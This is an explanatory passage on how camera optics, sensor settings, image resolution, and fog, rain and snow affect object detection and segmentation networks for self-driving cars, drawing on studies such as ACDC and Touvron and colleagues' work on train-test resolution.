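A lens spreads each point of light into a small spot, and any detail finer than the spot disappears. A sharper lens makes the spot smaller. Putting more pixels behind a soft lens makes objects larger in the image but no clearer.

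Each pixel on a sensor collects the light that falls on it. If another sensor of the same size has pixels half as wide, each pixel gets a quarter of the photons, which doubles the photon noise relative to the signal. The electronics also add noise, which matters most in low light. A high-resolution camera can therefore produce grainier night images than a lower-resolution one, although averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the grain.

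Exposure depends on the lens opening and the shutter time. A longer shutter time collects more light but smears anything that moves across the picture:

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways speed × shutter time ÷ distance

At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cyclist crossing 10 m ahead at 5 m/s blurs across 8 pixels in a 16-millisecond exposure and half a pixel in a 1-millisecond exposure. Instead of using a longer exposure, the camera can raise the gain, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal because it acts after the sensor has collected the light. In tropical sun, the example car's cameras would have used short exposures and low gain. In an Oslo winter, the same cameras would produce blur and grain that were absent from its network's training data.

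The camera then rounds each measurement to one of a fixed number of levels. An 8-bit camera has 256 levels and a 10-bit camera has 1,024, so the 10-bit camera can record smaller differences in brightness, such as those between a dark car and a dark road. The result is a raw image. In a colour camera, each pixel of this image measures only one colour, through its own small filter.

Software turns the raw image into an ordinary picture. Demosaicking estimates each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, and white balance scales red, green and blue so that a white wall looks white. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this scaling can vary by a factor of three or more between sensors and light sources. Gamma correction then raises each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power. A coat at 1% of full brightness stays at 1% if the power is 1 but rises to 25% if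 the power is 0.3.

Finally, the camera may compress the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people rarely notice. BDD100K's images are JPEGs, while KITTI and Cityscapes use PNG, which discards nothing. If a carmaker trains a network on compressed recordings but runs it on uncompressed images straight from the sensor, the training images differ from the live ones even though the camera is the same.

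### Pixels on the object

What matters for detection is how many pixels the object covers, rather than how many the camera has. Rearranging the projection formula gives the greatest distance at which an object is still large enough:

range = focal length in pixels × object height ÷ pixels needed

Suppose a detector can only find pedestrians who are at least 25 pixels tall in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it can detect a person 1.7 m tall up to 68 m away. With the same lens and a sensor that has half as many pixels in each direction, the focal length is 500 pixels and the range falls to 34 m. Halving the image's width and height before it reaches the network reduces the range by the same amount, so a higher-resolution camera adds little range if the software discards the extra pixels.

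Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + speed × delay

With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second before braking, a car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 52 m from 80 km/h. The 34 m range is enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Real detectors have no sharp cut-off, so the chance of a miss rises gradually with distance.

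Lowering image resolution reduces detection accuracy most for small objects. In *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026), reducing a detector's input from 1,008 to 644 pixels lowered its average precision from 70.7 to 65.4 for large objects and from 40.3 to 12.4 for small ones. Some of that loss may have occurred because the detector was not trained at the smaller size. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) avoided this problem by training a separate model for each size, and the models still missed fewer vehicles as resolution rose. The higher-resolution models also produced more false alarms, but some of these were real vehicles that the annotators had not labelled.

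Weng and Yun measured the effect of smaller images in a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. They fine-tuned a driving network for images at 75% of their original width and height. With the smaller images, the car ran more red lights but crossed lane markings about as often as before, since a traffic light covers far fewer pixels than a lane.

Full-resolution images take longer to process than smaller ones. When the researchers added a delay of up to 100 milliseconds, the car still completed at least 91% of its routes, but with 200 milliseconds it completed almost none. They therefore used the smaller images by default and switched to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light. This cut red-light violations from 42 to 15, compared with using the smaller images throughout. The simulator supplied the locations of the lights, which a map could provide on real roads.

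### When a sharper image scores worse

A network trained at one resolution can become less accurate when it receives more detail. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, showed this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained it on ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide and tested it at other sizes:

| Test image width (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
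|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

The network was most accurate on test images of 288 pixels, because the training program had cut out random parts of each photograph and enlarged them. As a result, objects in the test images were on average only 80% as large as in training. Enlarging the test images by a quarter corrected this, but enlarging them further made objects larger than in training. The larger images also changed the spread of values reaching the network's last layer. Retraining only the last few layers for images of 320 pixels raised accuracy at that size from 78.3% to 79.8%.

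*Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) tested eleven public models and found that the drop can be much larger in vision transformers. DeiT-S was right about 79.9% of photographs at its training width of 224 pixels. Enlarging the same crops to 896 pixels, which added no detail, reduced the model's accuracy to 31.3%. The enlarged images kept all the information in the small ones, so the loss is entirely due to the unfamiliar size. Accuracy was 41.2% when the 896-pixel images were made from the original photographs, which contain more detail.

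Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A transformer gives every patch of the image a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the most relevant patch gets half the total weight, and 196 equally irrelevant patches share the other half. If the image grows to four times the width, there are 16 times as many irrelevant patches. With all scores unchanged, the relevant patch's weight falls to

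196 ÷ (196 + 3,136) = 5.9%

Multiplying every score by ln(new number of patches) ÷ ln(old number), about 1.52 here, restores the weight to one half. When Bruce applied this correction without retraining, DeiT-S rose from 31.3% to 53.2%. Across the eleven models, however, the correction recovered a median of only 23% of the loss on the enlarged crops, so diluted attention cannot be the whole cause.

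Smaller increases in resolution often help. Seven of Bruce's eleven models, even without the correction, did better than at their training size when given about twice as many patches made from the original photographs. In *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, Kim (2026) took a traffic detector trained on images 704 pixels square and ran it unchanged at 1,120. Its average precision rose from 0.327 to 0.365, with a relative gain of 27% on small objects. Fine-tuning the detector at the larger size gave only 0.347, but Kim evaluated that version with a higher confidence threshold, which probably lowered its score. Kim also ran each version only once.

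Training on varied sizes can largely remove the problem, at least for classification. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* reports results for DINOv3, a large general-purpose model that produces image features for other programs to use.

That 2026 paper describes training a new final layer for each image size while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The mid-sized version's accuracy then stayed between 83.5% and 84.2% for image sizes from 256 to 768 pixels.

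### Which camera settings matter

Real datasets differ in their streets and labels as well as their cameras, so comparing them cannot show which part of a camera causes an error. In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) therefore rendered city scenes with physically accurate light, passed them through a simulated lens and sensor, and changed one property at a time. For each version, they trained a network from scratch on 3,000 images to find cars. They scored the networks by average precision at 50% overlap, and repeated training runs differed by about 0.01.

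| Test images | Trained on the same kind | Trained on another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Colour sensor, 10-bit | 0.80 | 0.79 (monochrome) |
| Monochrome sensor, 10-bit | 0.79 | 0.62 (8-bit) |
| Monochrome sensor, 8-bit | 0.79 | 0.72 (10-bit) |
| Colour sensor, 16-bit | 0.79 | 0.72 (10-bit) |
| Exposure set for the road ahead | 0.79 | 0.77 (set for the whole scene) |
| Exposure set for the whole scene | 0.71 | 0.71 (set for the road ahead) |

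Colour filters had little effect on performance, but a change of bit depth reduced it, even when the new images had a higher bit depth. Performance fell from 0.79 to 0.72 when a model trained on 10-bit images was tested on 16-bit ones. A 16-bit image can hold everything in a 10-bit one, so the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with 16-bit images.

When the camera set its exposure by the brightest part of the whole scene, a bright sky left the street too dark, and the network scored about 0.71 whichever images it had trained on. Changing the training images did not help because the dark images had lost detail in the street. The remedy is to set the exposure for the road.

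Gamma correction caused errors mainly when its exponent differed from the one used in training. Networks performed about equally well with a range of exponents if they were trained and tested on the same one, but poorly if the two differed by more than about 0.1. Demosaicking raised the score from 0.38 to 0.80 for 8-bit colour images but made no significant difference at 10 bits or more.

Networks trained on images from large pixels worked well on images from pixels half as wide, but networks trained on images from small pixels did poorly on coarser images.

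These results cover only cars, because the simulated pedestrians were less realistic. The researchers point out that colour may well matter more for traffic lights. Networks that start from large pretrained models may also react differently from ones trained on 3,000 images.

The newer RAWild experiments used real raw photographs and pretrained detectors. Accuracy again fell sharply when the researchers altered colour temperature, exposure or bit depth. Raw images scored lower than processed ones, with an mAP50 of 0.30 against 0.42 on one 24-bit dataset, whereas Liu, Lian and colleagues had found 10-bit raw images just as good. The pretraining probably explains the difference, because the detectors first learnt from ordinary photographs, which look different from raw ones.

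RAWild uses a small network to adjust each image's tones and colours before detection, based on the image's distribution of brightness. When the detector was trained on images from two cameras together, this raised mAP50 to 0.69, from 0.61 with raw images fed in directly, and added 3.5 milliseconds per image. The test shows that one detector can serve several known cameras, which is easier than handling a camera absent from the training data.

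Learned processing can depend on the camera. *UniISP* (2026) reports applying a processing network trained on Sony images to low-light Nikon images. Detection reached 32.1 mAP, 2.1 points below the result with raw images.

### Choosing the exposure for the model

Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which may not be the pictures a network classifies best. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that photographs a scene with several combinations of shutter time, gain and lens opening, runs the network on every shot, and keeps the one the network classifies with the highest confidence. The system does not require retraining the network.

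They tested it by photographing ImageNet pictures in a studio, first on a screen and then as prints under six kinds of lighting. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 12 models.

| Camera setting | On a screen | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Best single setting, chosen with hindsight | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Setting with the most confident answer | 85.6 | 59.8 |
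| Best setting for each picture, chosen with hindsight | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Choosing camera settings for each picture gave a gain of about 26 points over automatic exposure in both tests. For the prints, though, one well-chosen fixed setting did almost as well. Automatic exposure was also a weak baseline for the screen pictures, where even random settings averaged 65.6%.

The method is hard to use on a moving car. Trying all 27 combinations took 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m. Trying only the 18 fastest took 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels 2.2 m, but lowered one model's accuracy on the prints from 39.6% to 31.4%. The scene also changes between shots, and the longest shutter time, a quarter of a second, would badly blur images taken from a moving car. Baek and colleagues suggest that driving would need a version that tries only one or two settings.

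For object detection, the researchers tried scoring each exposure by the average confidence of all boxes above 0.6, and showed a few successful examples with dogs. This method is risky on a busy street. As with the confidence rule for relighting, a missed pedestrian does not lower the score, so an exposure that hides someone could still be chosen.

A car can instead combine several exposures into one image, which keeps detail in both sun and shade. In simulations by Liu, Lian and colleagues, combining exposures of 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds scored 0.78, about the same as a single exposure set for the road ahead. Combining exposures may help mainly in rare scenes with extreme contrast, which barely affect an average score.

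### New cameras in an existing fleet

When a carmaker fits a better camera, its existing training images still come from the old one. Tesla faced this when it moved its cars from Hardware 3 to Hardware 4. The front camera's resolution rose from 1,280 × 960 pixels to 2,896 × 1,876, according to Not Tesla App's *How to Check If Your Tesla Has Hardware 3 (HW3)*. If the horizontal field of view stayed the same, a pedestrian 30 m away would appear 2.3 times as tall in pixels, the same height as one 13 m away in the old images.

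Singh's *What's Coming in Tesla FSD V13* reports that Tesla trained version 12 of its driving software using the older cameras. Version 13 introduced full-resolution video from the new cameras and networks designed for it. Tesla released version 13 widely to Hardware 4 cars in December 2024, while preparing a separate version 12.6 for older cars (Electrek, 2024). The older cars also have slower computers, so the cameras were not the only reason for the separate versions.

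It is unclear how much the sharper images improved accuracy, because the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.26.7.10* (2025) also list 4.2 times as much data, five times as much computing power for training, and half the delay between camera and controls.

Software updates can change a camera's images without any new hardware. Armstrong's *Tesla's HW3 and HW4 Cameras* describes an earlier update that altered the white balance and colour balance of Hardware 3 cameras already on the road. A change meant to make pictures look better can make them less like the images a network was trained on, so carmakers should test it as carefully as a new camera.

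The simplest way to handle a camera upgrade is to shrink the new images to the old size and match the old colours and gamma. The old network should keep working, but the car won't see much farther. To use the extra pixels, carmakers need to retrain on footage from the new camera. They can also shrink that footage to train networks for older cars, but enlarging old footage cannot restore detail the old camera never recorded. Saving raw images makes later changes easier because carmakers can reprocess old recordings with new colour and gamma settings.

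## Fog, rain and snow

The example car's makers chose to leave out rain, which is common in the tropics, but they could hardly have filmed snow near the equator. Weather changes an image in several ways at once. Fog fades everything between the camera and the horizon, rain also wets the lens and the road, and snow covers the ground.

### Fog

Fog is a cloud of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Some of the light from a pedestrian never reaches the camera, and the droplets in between scatter daylight into the lens. The usual model adds the two effects for each pixel:

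observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t)

t = exp(−β × distance)

Here "scene" is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, "airlight" is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. β measures how dense the fog is.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, so β is ln(20), or about 3, divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50), or 22%, of its contrast.

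| Distance | Visibility 1,000 m | Visibility 300 m | Visibility 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 25 m | 93% | 78% | 47% |
| 50 m | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 100 m | 74% | 37% | 5% |

Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has 10% of full brightness and the wall beside it has 50%. In clear air, an 8-bit camera records them about 102 levels apart. At 50 m from the car in the densest fog in the table, both turn pale grey and the difference shrinks to 23 levels. That is still enough to detect the pedestrian, so a network that misses them probably does so because it never trained on fog. At 200 m the difference is a quarter of a level, which rounding removes, so a miss at that distance is due to lost signal.

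A program could undo the fog by subtracting the airlight and dividing by t. But dividing by 0.22 also multiplies the camera's noise by 4.5, and at 100 m the factor is 20. The program also needs the distance of every pixel, which a single camera can only estimate.

Driving more slowly helps more than one might expect, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. At 100 m visibility, a pedestrian at the edge of the stopping distance keeps 21% of their contrast if the car is travelling at 80 km/h (a stopping distance of 52 m) and 50% at 50 km/h (23 m).

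The model assumes uniform fog in daylight. At night, a car's headlamps light up the fog just in front of it, so the airlight varies across the scene.

### Rain

A raindrop moves during the exposure and leaves a streak. If a drop 2 mm wide falls at 6.5 m/s, 2 m in front of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its streak in a 5-millisecond exposure is about 16 pixels long and 1 pixel wide. The streak is faint because the drop covers each pixel for only a sixteenth of the exposure, and the next frame has streaks in different places. Streaks hide very little, but they add fine edges all over the picture that a network trained on dry-weather images has not learned to ignore. More distant rain is too fine to show as streaks and acts like thin fog.

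Drops on the glass do more harm. A drop 5 mm wide on a windscreen, 50 mm from the lens, blurs a patch roughly 100 pixels across, while a pedestrian 30 m away is 57 pixels tall. The patch stays in place until the wind or a wiper moves the drop. This is signal loss, so a wiper or a second camera will help more than extra training images.

Water also fills the rough surface of the road and makes it reflect like a mirror, especially at shallow angles. For a camera 1.5 m above a smooth film of water, the surface reflects about 18% of the light at a distance of 5 m and 73% at 30 m. The reflected sky can cause signal loss by hiding distant lane markings. The road also shows upside-down reflections of cars and lamps, and a detector may draw boxes around them or misjudge where the real car touches the ground. These errors come from unfamiliarity, since the real car is plainly visible above its reflection.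 Unfamiliarity also explains errors with umbrellas, hoods and the yellow rainwear that confused Koopman's early system.

### Snow

A camera cannot record a lane marking under 5 cm of snow. When snow hides markings and kerbs, the result is signal loss, and a self-driving car has to steer by something else, such as wheel tracks, parked vehicles or a stored map. Snow on a car's roof and bonnet changes its outline, but people still recognise it at once, so if a network fails to, the cause is unfamiliarity with snow-covered cars.

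Almost everything looks dark against snow, including pale clothes and grey cars that usually look lighter than the ground. Like a bright sky, snow can also make a camera's automatic exposure darken the image so much that people appear as silhouettes.

Snowflakes are larger than raindrops and fall more slowly. They appear as pale blobs, and one close to the lens can cover a distant pedestrian for a frame or two.

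### Detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on American images taken in clear daytime weather. The detectors lost much less accuracy in bad weather than at night. The table gives their relative drops in mAP50 on the Swiss ACDC dataset.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
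| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The researchers' formula replaces every negative drop with zero, so improvements are reported as zeros. Faster R-CNN, for example, scored 7% higher in fog (0.600) than in clear weather (0.559). DETR's larger losses are weak evidence against its transformer design, because it scored only 0.28 on clear images and was probably undertrained.

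The averages also hide large differences between classes. These are the ranges across the five detectors:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| People | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Trucks | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Buses | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |

All five detectors became about a tenth worse at finding people in fog, but four of them showed almost no overall loss because their results on buses improved. Buses count for a quarter of the overall score, although the foggy images contain only 23 of them. When only cars and people are averaged, YOLO11m's score drops by 5% in fog, 14% in rain and 4% in snow, compared with 27% at night.

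Most of the detectors' errors were missed people rather than false detections. When YOLO11m labelled something a person, it was right 75% of the time in clear weather and 72% to 81% of the time in the other conditions. But the share of people it found fell from 55% in clear weather to 47% in snow, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night.

By contrast, YOLO11m's "bus" labels were right 67% of the time on the American images but only 32% to 39% of the time in each of the four ACDC conditions, including fog. The drop varied little with the weather, which suggests that the change of country caused much of it. Swiss cities, for instance, have many trams, which a detector with no tram class may well label as buses.

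The rain figures are the least certain. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images, but *ACDC* (2021), the paper that describes the dataset, reports only 1,000. Mahin and colleagues do not explain where the other 661 came from.

#### Confidence

Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration. They grouped the boxes by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

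| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The other two YOLO detectors had errors of about 0.01 to 0.02 throughout. Mahin and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence of YOLO detectors stays reliable in bad weather is too strong, because calibration error can be small even when a detector's most confident boxes are badly overconfident. Suppose a detector produces 950 boxes with 2% confidence, of which 2% are right, and 50 boxes with 90% confidence, of which only 60% are right. The 50 boxes are 5% of the total and are overconfident by 30 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015. The calculation also leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses. The low errors are therefore compatible with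 the very poor calibration that pixel-labelling networks showed at night in SHIFT.

### The same streets in clear and bad weather

Researchers need clear-weather images of the same places to separate the effects of weather from those of country and camera. ACDC pairs each of its 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow or night with a clear daytime image of the same scene, and 1,503 of the clear images have labels.

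The ACDC paper trained DeepLabv2, an older network that labels every pixel, on the mostly German Cityscapes images, then trained further copies on ACDC's images of each condition. The scores are mIoU in percent.

| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC images of that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 57.6 |
| Snow | 40.2 | 56.8 |
| Fog | 33.5 | 52.2 |
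| Night | 30.1 | 45.4 |

The change of streets and camera lowered the Cityscapes-trained network's score by 13.4 points, about as much as the further 13.7 points lost with bad weather and darkness. The network scored 65.1 on Cityscapes' own validation images, 51.7 on clear ACDC images and 38.0 on the four bad conditions together. Mahin and colleagues' design cannot separate these two effects.

Among the copies of the network trained on ACDC, one trained on all four bad conditions scored 55.3 on them, 7.2 points below the 62.5 of one trained and tested on clear images. Training on bad conditions therefore closed about half of the 13.7-point gap, and unfamiliarity with those conditions had caused that half. Lost signal and scenes that are harder in other ways probably account for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because there were 1,600 training images for the bad conditions and 800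 for clear conditions, and because the camera was behind the windscreen only in fog, rain and snow.

Newer networks' scores fall less. The score of one based on SegFormer, a transformer design, fell 17%, from 68.4 on the clear images to 56.8 in the bad conditions, while DeepLabv2's fell 26%.

The results for individual classes show what training can fix. The last column of this table gives the score on clear images after training on clear ACDC images, which is a rough upper limit.

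| DeepLabv2 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on that weather | Clear-weather ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky in fog | 31.3 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Buildings in fog | 26.8 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| People in fog | 17.6 | 35.2 | 56.3 |
| People in snow | 50.4 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| Pavement in snow | 26.6 | 61.7 | 74.7 |
| Grass and soil in snow | 3.6 | 39.0 | 68.8 |

The network had trouble with foggy skies only because it had not seen them in training, and training on 400 foggy images solved the problem completely. It still had difficulty labelling people in fog. *ACDC* attributes this to the combination of low contrast and few pixels on people far from the camera, as the fog formula predicts. Snow hardly affected the labelling of people, but it made the ground very hard to label, and the network still confused road with pavement after training on snowy images.

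The annotators also recorded signal loss directly by labelling each bad-weather image on its own, then consulting the clear image of the same scene to fill in what they had been unable to identify. The researchers calculated how much a newer network, DeepLabv3+, would gain from being given the exact locations of these uncertain regions, using a score that rewards a model for marking them as unknown. The gain was 1.5 points in rain, 1.5 in snow, 4.4 in fog and 7.9 at night. By this measure, fog hides considerably more than rain or snow, although a few badly placed raindrops could still hide a pedestrian.

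#### Why the detection results disagree

Results for object detectors are less consistent. The dataset's makers trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, on Cityscapes and then tested them. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a third set of results, for a Faster R-CNN trained only on sunny daytime images and tested on a collection called Diverse Weather. The table gives each result as the relative change in mAP50 from clear daytime images.

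| Condition | Mahin and colleagues | *ACDC* | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | +7% to −3% | −16% to −24% | −33% |
| Rain | −19% to −35% | −8% to −14% | −46% (at dusk) |
| Snow | −16% to −24% | +8% to +13% | – |
| Night | −50% to −63% | −44% to −45% | −28% |

Night is harmful in all three, but the harm from fog ranges from none to serious. Some of this variation must come from differences in how dense the fog was. A pedestrian 50 m away keeps 86% of their contrast when visibility is 1,000 m but 22% when it is 100 m, and photographers may call both conditions fog. Researchers who report a score for fog should also report the visibility.

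The traffic differs too, even on the same streets. Faster R-CNN scored 45.4 for cars on ACDC's clear images and 51.9 on the four bad conditions combined, although darkness and fog cannot make cars easier to find. Its score for riders fell from 32.2 to 12.2. Returning to the same place keeps the buildings and road layout the same, but other cars have parked there by the next visit, and fewer people cycle in the snow. The clear score also covers the streets from all four conditions, so the apparent gain in snow may only mean that the snowy streets were easier.

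Researchers would learn more about the effect of weather from a camera fixed beside one road for a year, with hand-labelled images and a visibility meter next to it, than from another large dataset. Until someone publishes such a test, the pixel-labelling results are the better evidence, because roads and buildings don't move between visits.

### Training on real bad weather

Training on labeled real images is the most reliable remedy. The network HRNet scored 35.3 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes alone and 75.0 after training on ACDC. Faster R-CNN's average precision rose from 19.7 to 28.9 in fog, from 23.9 to 35.9 in rain and from 29.2 to 41.9 in snow.

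Adding bad-weather images to the training data did not make HRNet worse in good weather. Trained on ACDC and Cityscapes together, it scored 74.8 on ACDC and 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly above the 80.4 it reached on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes alone.

The tests suggest that a car should use one network in all weather rather than switch between separate networks for each kind. Four HRNets, each trained on one condition and used only in that condition, scored 70.9 overall, while a single network trained on all the conditions scored 75.0. The single network probably did better because it had four times as many images to learn from.

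Images of one kind of weather also help with others, as this comparison of DeepLabv3+ networks shows:

| Trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 38.0 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 |

The example car's makers could film rain at home on many afternoons, and that footage could help the car in snow. The network trained on rain scored 21.5 points higher in snow than the one trained on Cityscapes. Tropical rain would help less, because the network also learned about Swiss streets and the ACDC camera from the rainy ACDC images. Learning about the streets and camera alone raised DeepLabv2's score on clear images by 10.8 points.

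Labelling is the main expense, but the first labelled images bring most of the benefit. With DeepLabv2, 100 labelled images from the four conditions raised the score from 38.0 to 47.1. The score was 49.3 with 200 images and 55.3 with all 1,600.

### Synthetic fog and rain

The fog formula needs only a clear image and the distance of each pixel, so a program can add fog to labelled images and keep the labels. Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used dataset, consists of Cityscapes images with fog added this way.

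Training on synthetic fog brought no improvement in real fog. RefineNet, trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, scored 46.4 on ACDC's foggy images, while SFSU, trained on Foggy Cityscapes, scored 45.6. CMAda, trained on both synthetic fog and photographs of real fog in Zurich, scored 51.2. The real photographs may have helped partly because they show Swiss streets, as ACDC's do. GCMA, which adapts from Cityscapes to night-time images of Zurich, scored 52.4 in fog without being trained for it.

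The formula describes the loss of contrast well but leaves out other changes that come with fog. Real fog scatters sunlight in all directions, so cast shadows disappear, while a synthetic version of a sunny street still has them. In real fog, drivers also turn on their lamps, and the road is often damp. Errors in the estimated distances make the synthetic fog too thick or too thin in patches, typically around the outlines of objects. As with relighting, the example car's sunny footage would be a poor starting point for adding fog.

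Good results on synthetic fog do not guarantee good results on real fog. The synthetic dataset Foggy Cityscapes is the standard test for many methods that adapt detectors to new conditions. ACDC tested several of these methods on real bad weather, using the settings designed for Foggy Cityscapes, and two scored slightly below a detector with no adaptation. DA-Faster scored 19.8 and SADA 19.7, compared with 20.8 for the unadapted Faster R-CNN.

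Rain is harder to simulate because the streaks, which are easy to draw over a picture, are its least harmful part. To add a wet road, a program has to know the shape of the scene so that it can place reflections correctly, and it has to replace sunlight with overcast light. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) develops its training strategy using clear images from Cityscapes and images of real bad weather from ACDC. Including real bad weather is a sound choice, because a network that does well on synthetic rain may only have learnt to ignore drawn streaks.

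### Blurring the training data

Some researchers degrade the training data without trying to imitate weather, hoping the network will learn to rely on more robust cues. *In Rain or Shine* (Marathe, Walambe and Kotecha, 2022) reports great success with this approach, but the results for individual classes don't support this claim.

Marathe and colleagues trained a small detector on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on DAWN, which has 1,000 traffic images with fog, rain, snow or sandstorms. Its average precision fell from 74.95 on VOC to 3.75 on DAWN. A second detector, trained on COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, fell from 28.37 to 9.5. The researchers attribute the losses to a "good-weather" bias in the training images. But people and vehicles are often large and central in VOC and COCO images, so the subject and the camera changed along with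 the weather. Without clear-weather traffic images for comparison, the results don't show how much of the drop the weather caused.

The remedy was to blur the VOC images before training:

| Trained on VOC, tested on DAWN | Cars | Buses | People | Bicycles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Blurred images | 6 | 3 | 4 | 92 | 26.25 |

The sevenfold improvement in the average comes almost entirely from bicycles. The detector got worse at finding cars, and its score for people fell by half. A bicycle score of 92 in storms and fog is hard to believe, because the same kind of detector scored only 79 for bicycles on VOC's clear photographs. The most likely explanation is an error or a very small number of bicycles in the test images. The result is therefore not evidence that blurring protects a detector against bad weather.

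Zhang, Li and colleagues offer better evidence for a more elaborate version, which degrades the network's internal features instead of the pictures. During training, which uses only images of clear days, a program blurs the output of an early layer more and more over eight steps, while adding a little noise, to imitate gradually worsening weather. Two small networks process this sequence and adjust the detector's filters to suit it. Another loss term keeps each object's features recognisable throughout.

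| | Clear day | Fog by day | Rain at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own baseline, Faster R-CNN | 49.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| With blur and noise only | 54.6 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 41.2 | 39.7 |

Blur and noise alone added only one point in fog, so most of the benefit came from the other parts of the method. The full method improved the detector in every condition, including by 9.2 points on clear days, slightly more than in fog. The detector remained almost as sensitive to fog as before, with its relative loss falling only from 34% to 29%. In rain at dusk, the relative loss fell further, from 44% to 32%.

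### Borrowing the look of bad weather

Image translation makes labelled clear-weather pictures look like unlabelled pictures of bad weather. It suits a carmaker that can film a winter in Oslo but cannot afford to label all the footage.

FDA was the most successful of the eight methods that ACDC tested for labelling pixels without using labels for the target images, and it is also one of the simplest. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. FDA replaces the strength of the broadest waves in a clear picture with their strength in a foggy or snowy one. The clear picture takes on the other's overall tint and contrast, but its objects stay in place, so its existing labels still fit.

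Training on such images raised DeepLabv2's score from 38.0 to 45.7 across the four bad conditions. With a separate network for each condition, the score rose by 6.0 points in fog, 8.8 in rain and 6.7 in snow. Of the other seven methods, six made the network worse overall and one improved it by one point. Even FDA improved the network less than training on 100 labelled images did.

FDA's gain may also have had little to do with weather. When the researchers used it to adapt the same network to ACDC's clear images, the score rose by 9.4 points, from 51.7 to 61.1. The gap between clear and bad conditions grew from 13.7 points before adaptation to 15.4 points after. FDA seems to have corrected mainly for the new camera's colours and contrast, and left the network as sensitive to bad weather as before.

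For detection, the best result came from MIC, a method that does not change the style of the images. It hides random patches of unlabelled bad-weather images and trains the network to infer what the patches contain from their surroundings. It raised Faster R-CNN's average precision in bad conditions from 20.8 to 25.9, close to the 27.7 of a detector trained on 1,600 labelled images. The score for people rose from 22.8 to 40.0, but the score for buses fell from 19.6 to 8.2. Because the new images have no labels, MIC relies on the network's own predictions, which are poor for rare classes. A carmaker with a small labelling budget should therefore spend it on labelling buses and trucks.

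## Several conditions changing at once

A move to another country changes many conditions at once because they have common causes. Latitude and date determine the height of the sun, the length of the day and, to a large extent, the temperature. Cold weather brings snow, snowploughs, heavy coats and salt spray on the lens. The example car would encounter all of these on its first December drive in Oslo.

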